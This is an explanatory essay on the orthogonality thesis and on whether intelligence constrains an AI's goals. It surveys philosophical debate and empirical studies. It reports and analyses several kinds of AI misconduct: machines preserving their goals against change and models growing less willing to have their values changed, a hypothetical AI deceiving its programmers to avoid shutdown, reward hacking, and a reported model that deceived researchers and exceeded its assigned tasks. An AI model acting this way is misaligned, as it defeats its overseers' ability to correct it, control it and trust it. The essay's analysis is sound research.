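If "intelligence" means g, the orthogonality thesis suggests an empirical question about whether individuals with more general ability tend to have different final goals from others in the same population. Researchers could measure both and calculate the correlation. LeCun's remark that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead is a claim about such a correlation.

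Bostrom's own thesis is harder to refute, because it says only that the combinations are possible. If general ability and concern for others both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.5, about one in eight people two standard deviations above average in ability would still have less concern for others than the average person. Such a correlation would affect the size of the risk by making a brilliant but callous agent less likely, but it would not rule one out.

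Researchers who looked for this correlation in AI models would face the same complications as those who look for a general factor. If developers improved both the abilities and the safety training of their models each year, newer models would be more capable and better behaved, even if neither improvement affected the other. Comparing models of the same age and size would help.

A correlation would also describe only the population in which it was measured. The control premise concerns machines far more capable than any person or present AI model. Someone who used g in both premises would therefore have evidence about goals only from agents that people can still control.

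## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

An agent can do well on any of the measures described so far without considering whether its goals are worth pursuing. People do consider this, and many would say that someone who spent a lifetime counting grains of sand had failed to use their intelligence. Müller and Cannon's objection to the standard argument depends on whether a superintelligence could also judge its own goals.

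### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the standard argument are true only if the control premise is about general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis would cover only that part of the machine's mind, and the rest might affect its goals. Müller and Cannon therefore try using each sense in both premises.

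If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to count sand or make paperclips could think about that goal and give it up, so a mind far better than a human one should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon see four ways to defend the thesis against this argument. A defender could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect on their goals but never revise them, or that they would revise their goals but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four replies conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

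If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the control premise becomes doubtful. A superhuman chess or Go program threatens nobody, because it never leaves the "frame" of its game. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that leaves this frame to secure more computing power and electricity so it can play better. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to leave its frame like this already has general intelligence.

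They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

They also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. In the usual risk story, it can work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can realize that its power supply is relevant to Go, they see no reason why it could not also realize that its goal needs examining.

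A less arbitrary line might fall between rethinking one's means and judging one's final goals. The general rethinks everything below the level of the war, but she does it in order to win the war. Omohundro's computer looks beyond the chessboard in order to do better at chess. In another example, an adult lets a child win at chess, presumably having wanted the child to have fun all along. In each case the agent reconsiders its means, however broadly, in light of something it already wants. A general who decided that the war was unjust and refused to fight it would be judging the goal itself. The control premise plausibly requires the ability to rethink means, but the objection succeeds only if an agent with enough of that ability would also judge its final goals and replace the bad ones.

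### How a goal protects itself

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises of the argument for AI risk. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

He considers the four possibilities in turn. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can. It must also act on whatever goals it has, because in AI research a machine's goals are what it acts to achieve. He expects it to reflect on its final goals sometimes, though how often may depend on its design. His case therefore rests on the remaining possibility, that it would rarely or never revise them.

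Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly lead to fewer, so it keeps its present goal. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to change that goal, because he might then join the opposing team.

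Häggström allows for exceptions, but in his main one the machine still judges by its original goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine calculates that there will be more paperclips if it stops caring about them, so it rewrites its own goal.

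People change their aims far more readily than this, and Müller and Cannon rely on that fact. Häggström thinks people do so because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and try out aims until one feels right. On this view, their flexibility is a sign of confusion, and a superintelligence that clearly understood its own goal would have no need to search for one. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that the human equivalents of a machine's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on something that matters more to them. A basic drive therefore doesn't always ultimately decide a person's behavior.

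A more recent objection is that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Once the agent has dropped a goal, it can no longer fail in this way with respect to that goal.

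This is a good reason not to treat goal preservation as part of rationality. It is a weaker objection to Häggström's prediction, because his machine decides beforehand whether to change its goal. A planner that lists "change my goal" among its options and ranks them all by expected paperclips will rank that one near the bottom. The prediction covers only machines that work this way, not those whose goals drift without any decision or those that never formed a stable goal.

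The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker could not see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier aim turned up. He admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what his critics dispute. If every change of goal shows that the old goal was not final, then final goals are stable by definition, and the open question is whether real machines have any.

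Stuart Armstrong, who commented on Häggström's draft, pointed out intermediate possibilities. Suppose that a machine's goals change as it reflects and eventually settle. The orthogonality thesis implies that they could settle almost anywhere, while the most optimistic view implies that they would always settle on what is morally right. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, and which ones the machine reached would depend on where it started. Safety researchers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good results.

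### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought that people can have is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false thought, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible in the strong sense, because more intelligent agents are better at rejecting what is false.

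One thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has "negative utility". Whether this is true depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won, the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, and the program will correctly reject it. The phrase could instead mean that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The program could accept either claim and carry on regardless, because its only goal is to win at Go.

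Müller and Cannon suggested that a defender could rescue the orthogonality thesis by holding that no goal is really better than any other. They complained that those who warn about AI never state or defend this assumption, and added that anyone who held it could not even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that objective moral truths exist, yet says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day.

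Dung argues, without taking a position on moral truth, that intelligence could be closely connected to moral understanding even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because the thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and give faultless answers about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, its moral understanding gives it no reason to stop making them.

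*Orthogonality*, a page from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an intelligent mind could pursue a goal as dull as making tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would use every available skill to make more, even after realizing that cubes are boring. A second mind could do the same calculations about how to make cubes, but with the results directly controlling its actions, so it would not need a further motive such as feeding a family. It might ace an ethics exam, but it would still choose whichever option led to the most cubes.

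The distinction already applies to present-day language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that they have consistently high moral understanding, and that this makes them much less prone to exploit badly worded goals. This reasonably answers Russell's King Midas worry, but a machine could still know what people want without caring about it, like the con artist.

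### When moral knowledge would be enough

Häggström describes a combination of three philosophical claims that would defeat most of his reasoning. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in Häggström's sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

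If all three claims are true, a superintelligent paperclip maker will discover that it ought to stop, and will do so. He notes that philosophers dispute each claim. Dung reports from a 2020 survey that about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean toward realism, and about 41 percent toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would lower the figure. These percentages measure opinion, not the odds that the claims are true, but they suggest that neither side can treat the matter as settled.

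The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) makes the optimistic case in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He argues that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody can see or touch such facts, so the machine must reach them by general reasoning, which should also lead it to moral facts. It would see that the man in Parfit's example, who doesn't mind agony as long as it falls on a Tuesday, is mistaken, and that it is also a mistake to make paperclips at any cost. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a fully rational agent would then change its behavior, though he still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability near 50 percent.

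In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell accepts objective moral truths but disagrees about where reasoning leads. He separates procedural rationality, such as weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to what is worth doing. He thinks procedural rationality roughly corresponds to intelligence and substantive rationality to wisdom. Careful reasoning can make an agent's beliefs more coherent, but many different sets of values may be fully coherent, and nothing distinguishes the true set from the others. An agent that started far from the truth could reason perfectly and never reach it. This is a serious problem for the comparison with mathematics, because believing in married bachelors is contradictory but valuing only paperclips apparently is not.

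The motivational step is just as difficult. Many internalists claim only that a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it if he meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition, and even if it did, another motive might outweigh the moral one.

Dung argues that the unconditional version of internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it, would not help either. The standard challenge is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but reply that they are not making genuine moral judgments. They may be using "ought" to report what others call right, or they may lack the full concept. Internalism in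 this sense is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so it cannot be used to predict how a machine will behave. It is compatible with a superintelligence saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips, because internalists will conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

An optimist can answer that such a machine would lack some understanding, and that this gap would limit what it could do. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent could have flawless instrumental rationality without the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum essay, replies that a machine has to predict people to defeat them, and that it cannot predict them without understanding the morals that guide them. If those morals are true and motivating, the essay argues, they will then motivate the machine. This argument is weakest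 where it assumes that understanding what people believe leads to believing it. An anthropologist can predict who will observe a taboo, and how they will react when a stranger breaks it, without feeling bound by it. The essay acknowledges that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not be motivating.

Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested setting aside the Milky Way for human needs and giving up the other galaxies. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they do not advocate it. *Against Coercion*, published in November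 2026, holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

If there are no moral truths for an AI to discover, reflecting on its goals may make it no safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI able to ask how it got its goals and whether it endorses them may be substantially harder to align and control. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another forum essay, agrees with Müller and Cannon that general reflection would unsettle a simple fixed goal, but expects it to push a machine toward seeking ever more intelligence. So the claim that a superintelligence would revise its goals is reassuring only if there is some reason to think the revisions would be good for people.

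Häggström concludes that the Tall Order deserves some probability, which reduces the danger accordingly but does not eliminate it. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe over the following century at roughly 10 percent.

### Railton's entanglement hypothesis

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, offers a reason to expect intelligent machines to be moral that does not depend on the Tall Order. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests a "root connection" between learning about the world and learning to respond to its ethically relevant features, such as whether an action would hurt someone. If the two kinds of learning develop together, removing one would seriously damage the other, whereas engineers could remove an ethics module added to a finished intelligence without loss.

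Railton's main evidence comes from childhood. An infant who trusted nobody without proof would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust, so infants have to start by trusting people and become more selective later. By their second year, children try to help strangers finish tasks without being promised a reward. Railton reports that a two-year-old is about as good as a chimpanzee of the same age at solving problems alone. But the child can also join others in a shared task and divide the rewards, which gives her access to language and to what earlier generations learned. Language also depends on enough speakers being sincere that listening is worthwhile.

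The skills involved in this learning also help with moral judgment. A child who can tell an accident from a deliberate act can better predict what will happen next and judge whose information is reliable and who deserves blame. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are unfair or cause undue harm. Brain-imaging studies also support this link, since moral judgment relies heavily on a brain network that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking.

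Railton also cites research that finds psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. This contradicts the popular image of the psychopath as brilliant and calculating. He acknowledges that "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others, but he replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building and sustaining one.

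Dung replies to Railton as he replies to Müller and Cannon, by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. This does not fully answer Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features "and respond appropriately" to them, and who wants machines to give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton tries to show this with his hypothesis that learning requires dispositions to trust and cooperate. His hypothesis is therefore a stronger challenge to the thesis than the argument that a superintelligence would be good at ethics.

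*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Foxes and hares do learn different things because their needs differ. This supports a link between intelligence and some values, but it doesn't show that those values would include concern for others, since a fox's values serve the fox.

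Railton's argument does concern cooperation, but it also has gaps. A child has to win the help of particular people, while a machine can learn from what billions of people have already written, including what they wrote because they trusted one another. A machine could also cooperate only with copies of itself. The control premise requires only that a machine can exploit human society, and Railton concedes that Machiavellian people can succeed in this way. He hopes that superintelligent machines would see humans as more valuable as partners "than as peons or fodder", but that would depend on what people could still contribute.

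Railton's hypothesis could make the danger much smaller without refuting the orthogonality thesis, since he does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral. A correlation between general ability and concern for others could do the same.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, makes the disagreement more precise by comparing a superintelligence that makes paperclips because someone pays it with one that wants paperclips for their own sake. The thesis implies that the second could be just as good at making them. It would be false if the second needed "defects of reflectivity" to keep it from noticing that its goal is pointless, and those defects also made it a worse planner. Entanglement predicts such a gap in planning ability, and researchers can look for one in trained systems.

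### The argument with subscripts

Müller and Cannon's general and instrumental intelligence leave out a possibility between the two. Three subscripts make it visible:

- Intelligenceₜ is skill at finding means within a fixed task. A Go program has it.
- Intelligenceₚ is skill at planning in general. An agent with a high level of it can redefine its task, recognize its own place in the world, and understand what people value and why. The definition leaves open what the agent ultimately wants.
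- Intelligenceᵣ is reflective intelligence. It consists of intelligenceₚ together with the ability to judge final goals by whether they are worth pursuing, and to revise them accordingly.

| Sense | Control premise | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligenceₜ | Implausible, because the system never leaves its task | Close to true by definition |
| Intelligenceₚ | Plausible, if planning skill gives enough power in practice | Plausible, unless such skill brings good goals with it |
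| Intelligenceᵣ | Plausible for the same reason | Doubtful, because the agent revises goals that it judges to be bad |

The middle row allows a defender to restate the argument in a single sense:

1. AI with far more intelligenceₚ than people is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. More or less any level of intelligenceₚ could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
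3. Therefore, AI that is out of human control could have a final goal whose pursuit would destroy humanity.

This version does not equivocate, so Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument is invalid fails against it. Their complaint about an arbitrary line can also be answered. A machine with intelligenceₚ can entertain every thought on their list, including the thought that some goals are better than others. It differs from a machine with intelligenceᵣ in whether its conclusion about better goals changes what it does. Their other charge, that one of the premises may be false, remains open, and the conclusion is still only that a disaster is possible.

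Writers in 2026 still disagree about whether "intelligence" includes judging one's own goals. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that a superintelligence would surpass everyone in moral reasoning and reflection, and in acting on moral intentions where people give in to other desires. If the definition required these abilities, a paperclip maker without them would not count as superintelligent, but that would not show that such a machine is impossible. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for judging goals and "intelligence" for optimizing within a given goal. This usage fits the restated argument better because it leaves open whether an intelligent system would have good goals. But using separate words for the two abilities does not show that engineers can build one without the other.

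Even after the meaning of "intelligence" is settled, Müller and Cannon can still argue that no real agent would become superhuman at intelligenceₚ without also acquiring intelligenceᵣ. Häggström and Dung would answer that a planner judges any new goal by the goal it already has. Their answer depends on the assumption that training produces planners with definite final goals, which cannot be established from a definition of intelligence or a theory of moral judgment.

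## How strongly intelligence and goals are independent

Even if a superintelligence with a terrible goal could exist, anyone estimating the risk still has to ask how likely people are to build one. Bostrom's phrase "orthogonal axes" obscures this question, because people use it for at least three different claims:

- **Possibility:** more or less any level of intelligence could exist together with more or less any final goal.
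- **Statistical independence:** among possible minds, intelligence and final goals are unrelated, so knowing how intelligent a mind is tells an observer nothing about what it wants.
- **Independence in training:** the methods developers use leave the two unrelated, so a more capable system is no likelier to have good goals than a less capable one.

Airline pilots show the difference between what is possible and what is likely. An excellent pilot could want to crash the plane, since skill at flying does not rule that out. Passengers board anyway because such pilots are extremely rare.

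### What the usual arguments establish

Bostrom's own thesis is the claim about possibility. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a somewhat narrower version. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical ideals such as AIXI and as physical machines. He then argues that if people can build AI with human-level abilities, they can build it with an extremely broad range of motivations.

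When Armstrong posted *General purpose intelligence* online, he said he wanted to challenge the instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality. He would count the paper as a success if it made people argue for that view instead of assuming it. But showing that engineers could build a machine with almost any goal does not show which goals they will give it. Most developers want systems that people can live with, which may make good goals more common. Some goals may also be easier to build in than others, and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier than humanlike values.

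Statistical independence is hard even to state precisely, because it depends on how much weight each possible mind gets. If every goal someone could describe counts equally, goals compatible with human survival are a tiny minority. They are much more common if the weights reflect what engineers try to build.

Independence also does not by itself make the risk high. If one in ten minds at every level of intelligence had harmful goals, intelligence and goals would be independent, but a superintelligence would have only a one in ten chance of having harmful goals. If harmful goals became more common as intelligence rose, intelligence and goals would be related and the risk would be greater. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how often training would give highly capable systems harmful goals. The claim about training comes closest to addressing that, and it needs its own evidence.

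### When an agent gains by changing its goal

An agent's environment may also affect which goals it keeps. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish weak and strong versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that for more or less any pairing of intelligence level and goal, there is some environment where the two are compatible. The strong version holds that in any given environment, more or less any pairing is compatible. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version.

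One of these involves a promise. Suppose Alice can help a paperclip-making machine produce 100 extra paperclips, and the machine promises her a reward that would leave it with 10 fewer. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the machine will break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the machine first rewrites its goal so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises, and Alice can see the change, she will help and the machine will end up with 90 more paperclips. A machine can make its threats believable in the same way.

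Miller and colleagues say three conditions usually have to hold before an agent will rewrite its own goal. It must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least partly. A reputation for honesty might make the rewrite unnecessary, but not if the agent could gain enough from a single betrayal.

How much a machine changes its goal depends on the competition it faces. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goal, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. A machine that faces a few powerful rivals will probably change its goal somewhat. Among many closely matched rivals, a machine might have to give up almost all of its original goal to survive, and the survivors might end up with nearly the same goals.

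The standard argument usually concerns a machine with no serious rivals, but such a machine would have depended on people earlier. Miller and colleagues describe a weak paperclip maker that changes its goals to give real weight to its programmers' wishes, so that they won't turn it off, and keeps those goals after it becomes powerful. However, deceiving the programmers would have served its original goal better, so this route to safety requires people to be able to check a machine's goals.

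### Whether beliefs and values separate cleanly

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* questions the assumption that an agent has a separate part for its goals. She starts from Yudkowsky's stronger version of orthogonality, that an intelligent agent with a given goal need be no harder to build than the goal is to pursue. As she interprets it, this implies roughly that

length of the agent's code ≈ length of the code for intelligence + length of the code for the goal + a constant

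Taylor thinks intelligence and goals are not fully independent, because some goals fit naturally with the way a mind works and can reuse parts of it. She also rejects the view that all sufficiently intelligent minds want the same thing. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

One of her arguments is that agents describe their goals using concepts, and their concepts change as they learn. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but it might be a very awkward one for a mind that understood the world through much deeper physics. There may be no single correct way to translate the old goal into the new concepts.

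Another argument is that a change in beliefs can offset a change in values, leaving behavior the same. Suppose a farmer thinks that wet and dry years are equally likely. Wheat is worth 4 to her in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while barley is worth 2 in either, so wheat beats barley by 2.5 to 2. Her neighbor thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one but values any wet-year harvest half as much as she does. For him, wheat beats barley by 5/3 to 4/3, which is the same ratio. They would make the same choice between any two crops, so an observer could not tell from their choices that their beliefs and values differed. Beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values are independent of it. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that values and some of an agent's beliefs stay fixed while its other beliefs improve.

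A reader of the post answered that the possibility claim still holds, because an agent of any intelligence could have any consistent goal that it can state in realistic concepts. Many goals also carry over easily when an agent's concepts change. People who learn that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still want to drink it. The hard case is someone who wants to save souls and then stops believing that souls exist. She needs a new goal, and she can't derive one from chemistry and physics.

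Taylor's argument therefore implies that a machine's eventual goals are harder to predict, but not that they are safer. She guessed that the angle between intelligence and values was about three degrees, where 90 would mean full independence, but admitted it was unclear what question she was answering. The reader thought the angle was closer to 60 degrees.

### Selection for intelligence

If intelligence does change goals, competition might push them in a particular direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to making paperclips is possible, but argues that realistic training and competition would not produce one. Such a machine would have to keep redefining the human concept of a paperclip to fit its latest understanding of physics, and reject improvements to itself that threatened its goal. A rival that valued intelligence for its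 own sake would have neither problem, which would give it an advantage.

The usual reply is that a paperclip maker can do science and gather resources as means to its goal, so the goal may be only a small disadvantage. A reader of the essay also pointed to ants, which are very successful because they are well suited to their particular surroundings. Large numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

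The third objection, which the essay treats as more serious, is that a machine with a foolish goal might need to win only once, after which it would have no rivals. The essay responds that staying in power forever would still take a great deal of intelligence. It would, but a machine could have that intelligence and still want paperclips. Miller and colleagues likewise expect competition to change goals, which would otherwise stay the same.

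The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training goals even as their understanding of the world changes.

### Learning facts and values together

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel thinks orthogonality fails in language models for a different reason. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that these models learn facts and values from the same text. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not continue with "OK", because people rarely write that. Heylighen expects that a model asked for the most efficient paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh, even if it knew how.

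Heylighen also argues that real intelligence needs values to decide what to pay attention to. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. No computer could check them all, so an agent has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen thinks a model can use the many values that people express in text to decide what to ignore, and that an AI that cared only about paperclips would lose this guidance and be overwhelmed by the options.

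Chess programs suggest that this conclusion is too strong. They beat every human player without checking every sequence of moves, because they can recognize promising moves using methods that serve only the goal of winning. An agent does need some way to ignore irrelevant options, but it could do that without caring about people. Human writing also includes crime novels and histories of war, from which a model can learn how ruthless people plan.

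Heylighen's argument is strongest for a model trained only to predict text. Dung notes that developers also train commercial language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviors over others. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximize a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

### Skill at pursuing the wrong reward

Reinforcement learning provided early evidence that a system can be skilled without having good goals. Dung points out that much the same methods can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards. A system could therefore be superhuman at earning rewards while doing something pointless. In some video games, for example, systems learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the games as their designers intended.

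Dung also cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who tested this in four simulated environments. They varied an agent's ability by changing the size of its neural network, its training time, how finely it could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

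In these experiments, "ability" meant skill at one task. The result might be different with a broader measure, because a system with a lot of knowledge about people could infer what its designers meant, although it might not act on this.

Dung's rule also has an exception. If rewards are too rare, the system learns very little, so an agent rewarded only for finishing a very long game may end up less capable than one rewarded for exploring.

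### How preferences change with ability

Taylor argues that as agents become more intelligent, their preferences become more consistent, partly because inconsistent preferences can lose them money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item she started with.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked the models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then calculated a value for each outcome that best explained the choices. They measured ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

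More capable models had more consistent preferences. Random choices would produce a loop like the one above in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most over 60 percent of the time.

The content of the preferences also changed with ability. More capable models valued outcomes more similarly to one another and were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. But they were also less willing to have their values changed, which fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that models actively resist such changes. Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, made choices implying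 that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Intelligence and values were therefore related among these models, at least as MMLU measures intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because developers train the models on overlapping data. If so, training on other data might produce equally capable models with different values, and the correlation would reflect current training more than intelligence.

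The choice of measure may also have strengthened the result. A model answers both MMLU and the preference questions by picking a lettered option, so one that handles this format well will tend to do better on both. A measure based on long practical tasks would avoid that overlap. Using "optimization power" as the measure would create a different problem, because an agent needs a fairly stable ranking of outcomes to be scored on it.

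### Whether capable models fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they don't consistently pursue any goal. They had models attempt each problem many times, usually at least 30. They then divided the error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not:

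error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose an archer's arrows land 3 centimeters to the left of the target on average, with a typical scatter of 4 centimeters. Her mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and the variance, which is the squared scatter, makes up 64 percent of it. A model has high error-incoherence when most of its error comes from this kind of scatter.

The researchers tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, so harder problems taking longer doesn't fully explain the pattern. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the incoherence.

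The effect of intelligence was less clear. Hägele and colleagues used model size as an "imperfect proxy" for it and compared versions of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The larger versions' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate survey, one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

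Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. A blogger called RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. He also objects to the measure, because a model that almost never makes mistakes can still score as highly incoherent. For example, an archer who is off by 0.1 centimeters on average, with a scatter of 0.3, has an average squared error of only 0.1, but 90 percent of it is variance. She counts as more "incoherent" than the first archer, but she would be far more dangerous if she aimed at a person. In a reply, the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*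 adds that the experiments on reasoning length do not settle the conclusion either.

A different measure of intelligence could reverse the finding about scale. If intelligence meant the ability to complete long tasks reliably, more intelligent models would be more consistent almost by definition. The finding is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, since a model can have stable preferences between simple options and still make erratic mistakes over hundreds of steps.

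Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were essentially the intended ones. They worry that when developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias will come to dominate as other errors shrink. A highly capable model would then consistently do the wrong thing, as the video-game systems did.

### Changing values without changing the model's abilities much

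Experiments show that narrow fine-tuning, meaning extra training on one small task, can easily shift a model's apparent values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code that contained security flaws and not telling the user. Afterward, the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

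This experiment compared a model with a retrained copy of itself, so the main result did not depend on any measure of intelligence. It supports Taylor's doubts about a separate compartment for goals, since training on one skill affected behavior everywhere. But it is some evidence against Heylighen's view, because a model that had learned ordinary human values from text lost some of them after a little extra training, while keeping most of its knowledge.

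### Ability and alignment in a canceled model

Developers now test for ability and alignment separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release the model.

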